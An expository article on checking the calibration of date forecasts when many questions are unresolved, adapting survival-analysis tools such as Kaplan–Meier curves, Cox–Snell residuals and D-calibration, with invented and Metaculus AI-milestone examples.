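# Checking whether event-date forecasts are calibrated when many events have not yet happened

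## Date forecasts, unresolved questions and what calibration means

A date forecast is a probability distribution over when an event will happen. It divides probability across the whole future, with some before 2030, some between 2030 and 2035, and so on. A simpler forecast names a year or attaches one probability to one deadline. People make date forecasts about deaths, machine failures, floods, loan defaults and milestones in artificial intelligence. Calibration is the match between the probabilities and what later happens. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, takes the usual standard from the statistician A. P. Dawid: of all the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30 percent chance, 30 percent should occur in the long run.

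Anyone can apply that standard to forecasts of an election, or of the weather on a certain day, once the day has passed. Lehmann contrasts such scheduled events with events that can occur at any time, such as earthquakes, pandemics and technological milestones. When somebody checks a set of forecasts about milestones, some of the milestones have happened and others have not, and a forecast about an event still to come has not yet succeeded or failed.

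Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their field, survival analysis, supplies most of the methods for dealing with it. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces the field to Graunt's London life table of 1662 and to Halley, who used a similar table in 1693 to price annuities. Its terms still refer to death and survival, but the mathematics applies to any event with a date.

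### The forecast as a curve

Let T be the time at which the event happens, counted from the day of the forecast. The forecast is the cumulative distribution function

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that the event has happened by time t. The survival function is its complement, S(t) = 1 − F(t), the probability that the event has still not happened by t. It starts at 1 and falls.

The hazard describes the same forecast as a rate. If f is the probability density, the slope of F, then the hazard is

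h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The chance that the event happens in a short stretch of time, given that it has not happened already, is roughly the hazard multiplied by the length of the stretch. Integrating the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and S(t) = exp(−H(t)). Any one of these functions therefore determines the others.

One AI milestone question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus is *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). It concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In June 2026, the pooled forecast of 17 people gave a 26.5 percent probability to a date before 2030 and 7.3 percent to dates after January 2070. Its median was December 2035 and its upper quartile was August 2045. In the notation above, S is 0.735 at the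 start of 2030, 0.5 in December 2035, 0.25 in August 2045 and 0.073 at the start of 2070.

The average hazard between two dates is the drop in the logarithm of S divided by the years between them. From 2030 to the median, that is ln(0.735/0.5)/5.9, or about 0.065 a year. It is about 0.072 a year from the median to August 2045, and about 0.050 a year from then to 2070. So if no AI system had met the conditions by 2040, the group's forecast implies about a 7 percent chance that one would do so within the following year.

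The wording of a question determines which day counts as T. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called this a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicted that reaching a human understanding of the proof would be arduous. But Metaculus requires a system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the day of the announcement is not T. If a journal publishes a qualifying proof in 2027, T will be the publication date and F(T) will be below 0.265. That would be early under the forecast, but not very surprising, because a calibrated forecaster would see a value that low on about one question in four.

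### What an evaluator can record

Suppose someone evaluates a set of date forecasts on a fixed day. For each forecast, let T be the time from forecast to event and C the time from forecast to evaluation. If T ≤ C, the event has happened, its date is known, and the question is resolved. If T > C, the question is unresolved, and the evaluator knows only that T exceeds C. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the missing date lies to the right of the cut-off on a time line. The standard record for one case, as Chen sets it out, consists of the smaller of T and C and an indicator of whether the event happened by the evaluation date.

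The forecast's cumulative distribution function, F, converts the event date T and the evaluation date C into probabilities. The transformed date, U = F(T), is the probability the forecast gave to the event happening by the date it actually happened. The transformed cut-off, V = F(C), is the probability it gave to the event happening by the evaluation date. For a resolved question, the evaluator can compute both, and U is at most V. For an unresolved question, the evaluator can compute only V, but U must be at least V because F never decreases.

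T and C are both measured from a starting point, "time 0". Chen warns that an analyst must define it exactly for each case, for instance as admission to intensive care for a coma patient. For a forecast, the natural time 0 is when the forecaster made it. Two questions evaluated on the same date can therefore have very different values of C, such as four years for one and six months for the other.

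V exists for resolved questions too, but many medical datasets have no equivalent for patients who have died. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, mention that a patient's death can go unobserved because the study ends while the patient is alive or because the patient drops out after, say, 2.3 years. If patients drop out at random times, we can't know when a patient who died in the second year would otherwise have dropped out, so C is missing for exactly the patients whose T is known.

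A common closing date removes that problem. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) uses data on subscribers to a music streaming service, ending on 29 January 2017. Customers joined on different days, so the length of follow-up varies, but it can be calculated for all of them, including those who cancelled early. Kvamme and Borgan call this administrative censoring, and a set of forecasting questions with one evaluation date has the same structure. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes a still simpler case from weather services, a flood forecasting system that forecasts 168 hours ahead on every run, so C is the same number of hours for every forecast.

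Lehmann, too, finds censoring in forecasting data "far simpler" than in survival studies, since a forecast is censored only if its outcome is not yet verified. Censoring can still cause problems, because survival methods generally assume that it is independent, meaning that the time when observation stops gives no information about when the event would have happened. Evaluating all forecasts on the same date does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

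All of this requires the forecaster to supply F as a whole curve, or enough of it to read off F at the dates that matter. Lehmann's example is a set of earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008, giving probabilities for California over the following thirty years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes, with magnitudes up to 7.1, struck an area where the survey had put the thirty-year chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at under 10 percent. An evaluator can't tell from that figure what chance the survey gave such an earthquake by 2019. If the evaluator assumes that the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over thirty years becomes 1 − 0.9^(11/30), or about 3.8 percent, over eleven. Lehmann allows this kind of imputation but prefers to collect distributions over time from the start, because they give the probability of the event by whatever day the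 evaluation takes place.

### Why F(T) is uniform when the forecast is right

A short theorem links date forecasts to calibration. If F is continuous and correct, meaning that T follows F, then U = F(T) is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.

To prove it, pick any number u strictly between 0 and 1. Since F is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, it takes the value u somewhere. Let q be the last time at which it does, so that F(q) = u and F is larger than u at every later time. Then F(T) ≤ u holds exactly when T ≤ q, and therefore

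P(U ≤ u) = P(T ≤ q) = F(q) = u.

A quantity is uniform if, for every u between 0 and 1, it falls at or below u with probability u. Continuity guarantees that q exists. Only the second equals sign requires the forecast to be correct, because that step replaces the true probability of T ≤ q with the forecast probability.

Statisticians call F(T) the probability integral transform. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, credits Dawid with first proposing it as a check on forecasts, and Diebold, Gunther and Tay with developing it further. If a forecaster assigns positive probability to a single day, F jumps there and F(T) is no longer uniform. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) refers to a randomised version of the transform that is uniform even then. Uniformity also requires F to reach 1 eventually, which it will not do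 if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen.

The argument does not depend on the shape of F or the units of time. Correct forecasts give uniform values whether their medians are three months or thirty years away, so an evaluator can pool them.

Haider and colleagues show this with four cancer patients, each of whom has a predicted survival curve of his or her own. One patient had a predicted median survival of 85.5 months and died after 43.4. Another had a predicted median of 4.7 months and died after 7.5. Counted in months, the death at 43.4 was much the later of the two. Measured against each patient's own curve it was the early one, with U = 0.153, while the death at 7.5 months was late, with U = 0.696. The other two patients come out at 0.402 and 0.872, which leaves one death in each quarter of the scale. (Haider and colleagues work with S(T), which is 1 − U. If one is uniform,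 so is the other.)

This answers part of a worry that Lehmann raises about borrowing from survival analysis. Survival studies usually concern a population, such as people, machine parts or flowers, while a forecasting dataset may contain entirely unrelated events. That is an obstacle on the original time scale, because there is no reason for the dates of a mathematical proof and a volcanic eruption to have anything in common. But if the forecasts are correct, the transformed dates have the same distribution. The transform does not make the questions independent, however, and AI milestones that depend on the same advances may well arrive together. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) attributes to Diebold and colleagues a criterion that requires the transformed values to be independent as well as uniform.

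### What uniformity leaves open

Correct forecasts produce uniform values, but uniform values do not prove that the forecasts are correct. Pal describes the transform as giving only a necessary condition for an ideal forecaster, and a forecaster can meet that condition in two quite different ways without being ideal.

A calibrated forecaster may still know very little. Taggart and colleagues simulate 10,000 products whose time to failure is the sum of three independent random parts, which average three months, two months and one month. LowInfoLucy knows only the overall distribution of failure times. ModInfoMuli learns the three-month part in advance, and HighInfoHannah learns both the three-month and two-month parts. Each issues exactly the right distribution for what they know, so their transformed dates are all uniform, and a uniformity check could not tell them apart however many products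 failed. But the forecasters who know more give more useful forecasts. The standard deviation of the predicted failure time is about 2.4 months for Lucy, 1.7 for Muli and 1 for Hannah. On the continuous ranked probability score, an accuracy measure on which lower is better, they average 1.374, 0.949 and 0.495.

Hannah's and Lucy's forecasts differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), two calibrated forecasts of different sharpness differ only in the information behind them. As an extreme case, Haider and colleagues gave every patient the same average survival curve, and it passed their calibration test on all eight medical datasets. They call it "the least informative model" of those they compared. A forecaster who gave every AI question the same broad curve, fitted to the historical spread of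 such dates, could do equally well on calibration without being useful to anyone.

A forecast can also fail a calibration check and still be useful. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* notes that a sharp but biased weather forecast can have a smaller mean squared error than climatology, the long-run record of the weather. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* quotes a principle that many forecasters follow, to "maximize sharpness subject to calibration", but adds that not everyone accepts sharpness as a separate criterion.

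The other possibility is that the individual forecasts are wrong but their errors cancel. For example, a forecaster might expect mathematical milestones too late and robotics milestones too early, with equally many questions of each kind. The mathematical events happen earlier than forecast, so their transformed dates cluster near 0, say with density 2(1 − u). The robotics events happen later than forecast, so their transformed dates cluster near 1, say with density 2u. Averaged over all the questions, the density is exactly 1, which is uniform. Yet three quarters of the mathematical values lie below 0.5, compared with one quarter of the robotics values, and anyone who relied on the forecasts in either field would have been misled.

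Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, draw the same distinction with an example of six patients. The patients' values fall two to a bin in three equal bins, but when the patients are split into two groups, one group has nobody in the top bin. They call the pooled property marginal calibration and the property within groups conditional calibration. Checking each case separately would be ideal, but each case has only one outcome. If the same question could be rerun a thousand times, one could tell from the thousand values of U whether its curve was right. A single U of 0.04 is compatible with a correct forecast and an unlikely event. Splitting the questions into groups is a practical compromise, but with only a handful of resolved AI questions, the groups soon become too small to support any conclusion.

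### One forecast per question, at a stated time

Forecasts change over time. In August 2025, the median of Metaculus's pooled forecast for the Millennium problem question was August 2035. By June 2026, it had moved to December 2035. Each version is a different F and would give a different U for the same event, so a calibration check needs a rule that selects one forecast per question. The rule must not depend on the outcome.

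Using the last forecast before each event makes the calibration check invalid, even if that forecast is the best informed, because which forecast is chosen depends on T. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a constant hazard of 0.09 a year and reissues the forecast every month. When the event happens, the latest forecast is less than a month old and gave the event a probability of less than 0.01 of happening so soon. U would therefore be below 0.01 for every resolved question, and a perfect forecaster would seem to predict events far too late.

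Treating each monthly update as a separate case does not help much, since one event would then count dozens of times. Haider and colleagues avoid both problems by basing predictions only on information available at a fixed starting time, such as the start of treatment. A forecasting platform could similarly use the forecast that stood a set number of days after the question opened. For example, Metaculus lists a "spot scoring time" of 4 October 2024 for the Millennium question, three days after it opened. From here on, calibration refers to one forecast per question, made at a stated time.

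### Ten invented questions

The following invented data cover ten questions with one forecast each, all evaluated on 1 July 2026. Four questions have resolved and six have not.

| Question | Status on the evaluation date | U = F(T) | V = F(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | resolved | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 2 | resolved | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | resolved | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | resolved | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | unresolved | above 0.08 | 0.08 |
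| 6 | unresolved | above 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 7 | unresolved | above 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | unresolved | above 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | unresolved | above 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | unresolved | above 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each row of the table is based on dates that the table doesn't show. For question 2, suppose the forecaster made the forecast on 1 July 2022 with a constant hazard of 0.0892 a year. Then F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.0892t), with t in years, and the median falls in April 2030. The evaluation date is four years after the forecast, so V = 1 − exp(−0.0892 × 4) = 0.30. The event happened on 5 September 2023, 1.18 years after the forecast, so U = 1 − exp(−0.0892 × 1.18) = 0.10, which means the forecaster had given it a 10% chance of happening by then.

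Question 8 has the same V but may have a quite different history. Its forecaster could have made a forecast on 1 January 2026 with a median in December 2026 and a cumulative probability that reached 0.30 after only six months. The event has not happened by 1 July 2026, so the evaluator knows only that its U will be above 0.30, whether the event is a week away or comes in 2040.

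## Why resolved questions alone mislead, and how a Kaplan–Meier curve corrects this

The four resolved questions in the table have transformed dates of 0.04, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.35. All four events happened before the median of their forecast, so anyone who checked only these questions would conclude that the forecaster expects events to happen later than they do. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test seems to confirm this. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the share of values at or below any point and the share expected under a uniform distribution. At 0.35, the observed share is 100 percent and the expected share is 35 percent, so D is 0.65. With four values, the test rejects uniformity at the 5 percent level when D exceeds 0.624.

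The rejection is a mistake, because even correct forecasts would not spread the resolved values evenly from 0 to 1. If an event's U is above its V, the event has not happened yet and the question is unresolved. Question 1 has a V of 0.25, so it could not have been in the resolved group with a U of 0.6.

### What correct forecasts imply for a resolved question

Suppose that a forecast is correct and that the cut-off C is independent of the event time T. For any u up to V, the chance that U is at most u, given that the event has happened by the cut-off, is

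P(U ≤ u | T ≤ C) = P(U ≤ u) / P(U ≤ V) = u / V.

The numerator and denominator are each the probability that a variable uniform on 0 to 1 falls below some limit, and that probability equals the limit. A resolved question's U is therefore uniform on 0 to V. Li, Wu and Feng (2019), in *Model Diagnostics for Censored Regression via Randomized Survival Probabilities*, use the equivalent fact that, among cases that fail before time c, the survival probability S(T) is uniform between S(c) and 1.

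If the forecasts for the four resolved questions are correct, each U should average half of its V. These expected values are 0.125, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.181. The observed mean of U is 0.178, which is close to that. The events look early only if the observed mean is wrongly compared with 0.5.

More data makes the faulty test worse. If every V in a dataset is at most 0.5, every resolved U is also at most 0.5, so D is at least 0.5. With seven resolved questions the critical value is 0.483, so the test would always reject, even for a perfect forecaster.

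Dividing each U by its V puts the resolved questions back on a common scale, because U/V is uniform on 0 to 1 when the forecast is correct. The four ratios, 0.16, 0.33, 0.55 and 0.70, are spread fairly evenly, and D falls to 0.30.

RDocumentation's manual page for *val.surv*, a validation function in R, describes a graphical version of the check. The function plots 2U/V for the resolved cases, smoothed against predicted risk, and a well-calibrated model should give a flat line at 1. In the example, the four values of 2U/V average 0.87. The standard error for four such values is 0.29, so this average is well within the range expected by chance. The check requires V for the resolved cases, which a common evaluation date provides.

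However, the ratio check ignores how many questions resolved. Suppose a forecaster doubles every probability up to the evaluation date, giving 0.10 where 0.05 was right and 0.40 where 0.20 was right. U and V both double, so U/V is unchanged and still uniform, but only half as many events happen as the forecaster expected. An evaluator can detect this error only by including the unresolved questions.

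### The same bias in yes-or-no forecasts

Lehmann calls the distortion "surprisingly-early bias" and demonstrates it on a simpler kind of forecast, the probability that an event will happen by a stated deadline. The simulation has 100,000 independent events, each with its own normal distribution of possible dates, and a perfect forecaster who knows every distribution. Each event gets a random deadline, and the forecast is the true probability that the event happens by then. Lehmann takes ten snapshots at equal intervals and plots how often events happened against the forecast probabilities. The plot falls on the diagonal only in the last snapshot, when all the deadlines have passed. In the other nine, events happen more often than the forecaster predicted.

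Resolved questions alone mislead because a question can resolve yes at any time before its deadline but can resolve no only once the deadline passes. Take 1,000 questions, each with a correct forecast of 30 percent. For 500 of them the deadline has passed, and 150 have resolved yes and 350 no. For the other 500 the deadline is still ahead. If half of the events that will happen by then have already happened, about 75 of these questions have resolved yes, and none has resolved no. An evaluator who counts only resolved questions finds 225 yeses among 575, or 39 percent.

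Lehmann then looks for the bias in real data from Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events that had verified outcomes in August 2024. Only 35 of the events had scheduled resolution dates later than that. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in 2021. For a given forecast, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often with those 35 included than without them. Lehmann points out that an upward shift is expected, since all 35 events must have happened to be in the data. The size of the shift is more interesting, because these events make up only 1.7 percent of the sample. Their share would be far larger in a set of long-range questions, where most deadlines are still ahead. For instance, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that six of the seven AI date questions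 that had resolved did so early, and names this same selection effect as an obstacle to interpreting them.

Lehmann removes the bias by keeping only forecasts whose scheduled resolution date has passed, whether or not the event has happened. This works because whether a question is included no longer depends on its outcome. According to Lehmann, Metaculus already adjusts for this bias in its public track record.

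However, the filter discards known outcomes, such as the fall of Kabul, and it can discard every long-range forecast. Under it, nobody could evaluate the thirty-year California earthquake forecasts until 2038, and the whole range of the Millennium problem forecast would take even longer to pass. With a date forecast, the evaluator can instead read F at a date that has already passed.

Filtering also uncovers errors that the selection had partly hidden. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, apply the filter to Metaculus data and compare scheduled events with events that could happen early. When forecasters had said 25 percent, 23.2 percent of the scheduled events happened but only 17.1 percent of the unscheduled ones. Forecasts of unscheduled events were therefore too high. Without the filter, surprisingly-early bias, which makes forecasts look too low, would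 have hidden part of this error.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the excess to impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so a forecaster who prefers early rewards gains by overstating the chance of an early event. Hoga and Lehmann derive the size of this effect for a forecaster who receives the continuous ranked probability score when the event happens and discounts later rewards. If the event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and the forecaster discounts at 10 percent a year, the forecaster does best by reporting a 62 percent chance that it happens in the first five years, when the true chance is 50 percent.

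The gap remains when Hoga and Lehmann compare forecasts by the same person and balance the topics. They concede that some cognitive bias tied to unscheduled events could produce the same pattern. As evidence against this, they point to 197 events that could resolve early only by being ruled out, where impatience should lower forecasts. Those forecasts were somewhat lower, though the pattern was less clear. Most of the forecasts in their data looked less than a year ahead, so the size of the effect on long-range AI questions is unknown.

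They also warn against splitting forecasts by how long the event took. If the split is at one year, for example, the events that happened within the year include a surplus that came earlier than expected, and the rest include a surplus that came later than expected, so a perfect forecaster would look miscalibrated in both groups.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the same point with supermarket sales. A correct forecast gives every item some positive expected number of sales, so every item that sold nothing was, in hindsight, forecast too high. Tichy advises grouping cases by their forecast and then looking at the outcomes, never the reverse. Checking only resolved questions breaks this rule because it selects cases by an outcome, whether they have resolved.

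Forecasters who knew about such a check could exploit it. To make the resolved values uniform on 0 to 1, a forecaster with correct beliefs F would have to report F(t)/V up to the evaluation date. That curve reaches 1 at the evaluation date, so the forecaster would be claiming that every event was certain to happen by then. The check would not count the six of the ten events in the example that had not happened by that date.

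### Building the curve step by step

The evaluator can use unresolved questions without knowing when their events will happen. Question 9 has a V of 0.45, which means the forecast gave its event a 45 percent chance of happening in the period observed so far, and it did not happen. Question 5 gives the same kind of evidence, but its V of 0.08 covers only the first 8 percent of the forecast probability. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each case for as long as it was observed. Medical researchers usually apply it to survival times in months or years, but here the horizontal axis is the transformed scale from 0 to 1.

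The curve starts at 1, meaning that no events have happened. It drops only at the transformed dates of resolved questions. At each of these, the evaluator counts the questions still under observation, which survival analysts call the number at risk, and lowers the curve by the fraction of them that had the event. Chapfuwa, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *Survival Function Matching for Calibrated Time-to-Event Predictions*, write the step as

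K(uᵢ) = K(uᵢ₋₁) × (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

with the letters changed here to fit the transformed scale. K is the height of the curve, nᵢ is the number at risk and dᵢ is the number of events at uᵢ.

At 0.04, all ten questions are at risk and one event happens, so the curve falls to 9/10, or 0.90. Observation of question 5 stops at 0.08, leaving eight questions at risk for the next event at 0.10, where the curve falls to 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.7875. Questions 6 and 7 drop out at 0.15 and 0.20, leaving five at risk for the event at 0.22, where the curve falls to 0.7875 × 4/5 = 0.63. Question 8 drops out at 0.30, leaving three at risk for the event at 0.35, where the curve falls to 0.63 × 2/3 = 0.42.

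| Transformed date | Number at risk | Height of curve | Estimated share happened | Share if forecasts are correct | Greenwood standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0.7875 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.22 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The multiplication works because the chance of getting past 0.35 without the event is the chance of getting past 0.04, times the chance of then getting past 0.10, and so on through 0.35. Estimating each factor requires only the questions still under observation at that point, so question 5 is used for the first factor but not the others.

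The same arithmetic can be described with weights. Each question starts with a weight of one tenth. When a question drops out unresolved, its weight is shared equally among the questions still under observation, since its event must come later. The event at 0.04 then removes a weight of 0.10, the event at 0.10 removes 0.1125, the event at 0.22 removes 0.1575 and the event at 0.35 removes 0.21. The last event counts for more than twice as much as the first because it also carries weight from questions that dropped out before it.

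Simpler estimates of the share at 0.35 have faults. Dividing four events by ten questions gives 40 percent, but this assumes that the event in question 5 did not happen by 0.35, although observation ended at 0.08. Another option is to keep only the questions with a V of at least 0.35, which is Lehmann's filter applied to the new scale. That leaves questions 3, 4, 9 and 10. The event happened by 0.35 in two of these four, or 50 percent. This estimate has no selection bias, but it discards six questions, including two that resolved. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 58 percent uses all ten.

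The method needs independent censoring on the transformed scale. Redistributing question 5's weight makes sense only if its U is likely to resemble those of the remaining questions. This holds when the forecasts are correct and the cut-offs are independent of the event times, because every U is then uniform whatever its V.

### Reading it against the diagonal

If the forecasts are correct, a share u of the events should have happened by the time their forecasts put the probability of that at u. The usual plot therefore compares one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve with the 45-degree line. Events are happening earlier than forecast where the plotted curve is above the line, and later where it is below. If the forecast distributions are too narrow, too many events fall near u = 0 and u = 1, so the curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle.

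In the example, the curve implies that 58 percent of events have happened by 0.35, where 35 percent should have. Whether a gap of 23 points means anything depends on the uncertainty of the estimate, and the customary measure is Greenwood's formula. It adds up dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) over the events so far, takes the square root and multiplies by the height of the curve:

0.42 × √(1/90 + 1/56 + 1/20 + 1/6) = 0.21.

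The gap is 1.1 standard errors, which chance alone often produces. An approximate 95 percent interval for the share of events that had happened runs from 0.17 to 0.99. So the full data give no good reason to reject the forecasts, although the test on four resolved questions had rejected them. The data also give little reason to trust the forecasts, because an interval that wide is consistent with badly wrong forecasts too.

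The last term inside the square root, 1/6, is about two thirds of the sum. It comes from the event at 0.35, when only three questions were at risk. That event also creates most of the gap. Just before it, the curve stood at 37 percent, two points above the line, and the event raised it by another 21 points. With so few questions, the curve rises in large steps, and it will usually look worst immediately after an event.

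*Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* warns that Greenwood's formula underestimates the variance, and offers an alternative based on an "effective" sample size, the number of questions still event-free divided by the height of the curve. At 0.35, two questions are still event-free and the curve's height is 0.42, so the effective sample size is 2/0.42, or about 4.8. The ten questions are therefore about as informative at that point as five fully observed ones would be, and the resulting standard error is 0.23.

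Checking whether the diagonal stays inside a separate 95 percent interval at every point can also mislead. Each interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the truth at its own point, so the chance that at least one misses is higher. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports 1,000 simulations of 200 cases each, in which the pointwise 95 percent limits contained the whole true curve, over the range examined, only 38.8 percent of the time. An evaluator who rejected forecasters whenever the diagonal left such limits would wrongly reject most of those who were perfectly calibrated. Judging the whole curve requires simultaneous bands, which are wider. Alternatively, the evaluator can test a single point chosen before looking at the data.

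No question in the example has a V above 0.60, so the curve ends there. Between 0.45 and 0.60, it depends on question 10 alone. Qi and colleagues found a similar limitation in several medical datasets, where the Kaplan–Meier curve stopped while the estimated survival probability was still high. Their earlier recalibration method therefore had nothing reliable to extrapolate from.

The curve also cannot test the part of a forecast after 1 July 2026, because every U and V in the table comes from the part before that day. Two forecasters could agree up to then and disagree completely afterwards, with one placing all the remaining probability before 2030 and the other placing it after 2100. Their table values and curves would be identical until more time had passed.

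### Cox–Snell residuals and random fill-ins

Medical papers often show the same comparison on a different scale, using Cox–Snell residuals. A case's residual is −ln S(T), the forecast's cumulative hazard at the event date, which equals −ln(1 − U). If the forecasts are correct, the residuals follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so their cumulative hazard is a straight line of slope 1. When some cases are censored, analysts estimate that cumulative hazard by Kaplan–Meier methods and plot it against the 45-degree line. According to Li and colleagues, this is probably the most common diagnostic plot in practice.

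The two plots contain the same information. The event at U = 0.35 has a Cox–Snell residual of 0.43, and the estimated cumulative hazard there is −ln 0.42, or 0.87. These values express the same gap as 35 and 58 percent on the uniform scale. But the exponential scale gives the last few percent of a forecast much more room. The stretch from U = 0.90 to U = 0.99 is as long as the stretch from 0 to 0.90, although a correct forecast puts ten times as many events between 0 and 0.90. The uniform plot is easier to read because equal lengths hold equal shares of the forecast probability. RDocumentation cautions that the Cox–Snell plot is "not very sensitive to model lack of fit", and the same is true of the uniform plot.

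Some analysts prefer one number per case so that they can use ordinary tests and scatterplots. An old method replaces each censored value with a fixed guess, such as the midpoint between V and 1, which is 0.80 for question 10. Li and colleagues object that the resulting values have no standard distribution even when the model is correct, because their distribution depends on where the cut-offs fall.

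They give each unresolved question a random value drawn uniformly between V and 1. If the forecasts are correct, a question resolves with probability V, and its U is then uniform on 0 to V. It stays unresolved with probability 1 − V, and its random value is then uniform on V to 1. The completed values are therefore uniform on 0 to 1, and any standard test of uniformity applies.

But because the values are random, two people who analyse the same data can get different p-values, so Li and colleagues have to supply a bound that summarises many repeated draws. A more basic problem is that the random values are generated under the assumption being tested. In the example, six of the ten values would be drawn from the distribution that correct forecasts imply, which would dilute the evidence from the four real dates. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, overall tests on the randomised values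 were less powerful than a traditional test for censored data.

The randomised values were better at showing where a model fails. In data on breast cancer recurrence, they revealed a curved relationship with one of the patient characteristics that did not show up in the Cox–Snell plot or the overall tests. Distribution calibration, the usual binned test in this field, also fills in the missing values by assuming the forecasts are correct, but it spreads each one over its possible range instead of drawing a value at random.

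### KM-calibration is a different check

Survival researchers also use the name "KM-calibration" for a comparison that doesn't transform the dates. They average the predicted survival curves of all the patients and compare the result with the Kaplan–Meier curve of the patients' actual survival times, in months or years. Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Conformalized Survival Distributions*, trace KM-calibration to Chapfuwa and colleagues, who at first compared the curves by eye. For five models of survival among seriously ill hospital patients, they saw that most underestimated survival at almost every point. Qi and colleagues measure the squared distance between the two curves, averaged over time.

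For forecasting questions, the equivalent check would compare the average forecast probability that an event happens within one year, two years and so on with the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that happened by then. This is a reasonable check, but a forecaster can pass it by getting the overall shares right, even if the probabilities for individual events are wrong.

Suppose that in each of many pairs of questions, one event has a true median of one year and the other a true median of ten years, both with constant hazards, and the forecaster swaps the two curves. The average of the forecasts is exactly right, so KM-calibration is perfect, but the transformed dates are far from uniform. Events expected in about ten years tend to happen in the first few years, which gives very low values of U, and events expected within a year or so tend to take much longer, which gives very high ones.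 About 33 percent of the values fall below 0.1 and 40 percent above 0.9, when each of these ranges should contain 10 percent. A Kaplan–Meier curve of the transformed dates would show this, at least if observation lasted long enough.

### Whether the questions need to form a population

Lehmann objects that forecasting questions, unlike patients, do not form a population. Hoga and Lehmann add that survival analysis deals less with forecasting than with inference, such as estimating the life expectancy of a group. Lehmann's objection is fair when applied to KM-calibration. A hospital can use the share of its patients who survive two years, but the share of ten unrelated questions that resolve within two years mostly reflects which questions somebody chose to ask.

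The objection applies less to the curve of transformed dates, because its reference line comes from U being uniform when the forecasts are correct, not from any population. An evaluator can therefore test whether all the forecasts are correct without assuming that the questions have anything else in common. The standard errors do require the questions to be independent, but patients in the same hospital may not be independent either.

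This defence covers only the test. If the forecasts are wrong, the values of U no longer have a common distribution, and the height of the curve is an average over different kinds of error that depends on the cut-offs. The forecaster described earlier expects mathematical milestones too late and robotics milestones too early, with errors that cancel exactly when all the dates are known. If the mathematical questions all have a V of 0.2 and the robotics questions all have a V of 0.9, both fields are under observation up to 0.2, so their errors cancel and the curve follows the diagonal. Beyond 0.2 only robotics remains, and the curve falls below the diagonal. At 0.5 the curve's estimate is that 37.5 percent of events have happened, although the true figure for the two fields together is 50 percent. An evaluator would conclude that the forecaster expects events somewhat too early, which is the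 opposite of the truth for half of the questions. If both fields had the same long V, the evaluator would have seen no error.

*X-CAL* (2021) notes that a pooled curve also cannot distinguish forecasts that give each case its true distribution from forecasts that give every case the same overall distribution. Li and colleagues compare overall checks of this kind to taking a patient's blood pressure, a sensible first step that may miss the disease and rarely identifies it. A newer method, *KSP* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), recalibrates survival models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure that needs neither bins nor a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

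As a stricter check, RDocumentation recommends drawing a separate curve for each level of an important variable. Separate curves for the mathematics and robotics questions would already show the problem at 0.2, where each curve should be at 20 percent but mathematics would be at 36 percent and robotics at 4 percent. That difference is large if each field has hundreds of questions, but with five in each, the gap between 20 and 36 percent is only about one event.

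## Distribution calibration: the binned test and its treatment of unresolved questions

A Kaplan–Meier curve of the transformed dates shows whether events run ahead of the forecasts or behind them, but the evaluator still has to decide how large a gap counts as a failure. Distribution calibration, or D-calibration, gives a yes-or-no answer. Haider and colleagues described it in a 2018 preprint, published as a journal article in 2020. The test is simple and works well when most of the events have happened, but it passes nearly every forecaster when most have not, because it fills in the missing dates by assuming that the forecasts are correct.

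### Bins and expected counts

The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into K bins of equal width and counts the transformed dates in each. Correct forecasts make U uniform, so each bin should hold about n/K of the n questions. Pearson's statistic measures how far the counts Nₖ are from that:

X² = Σ (Nₖ − n/K)² / (n/K).

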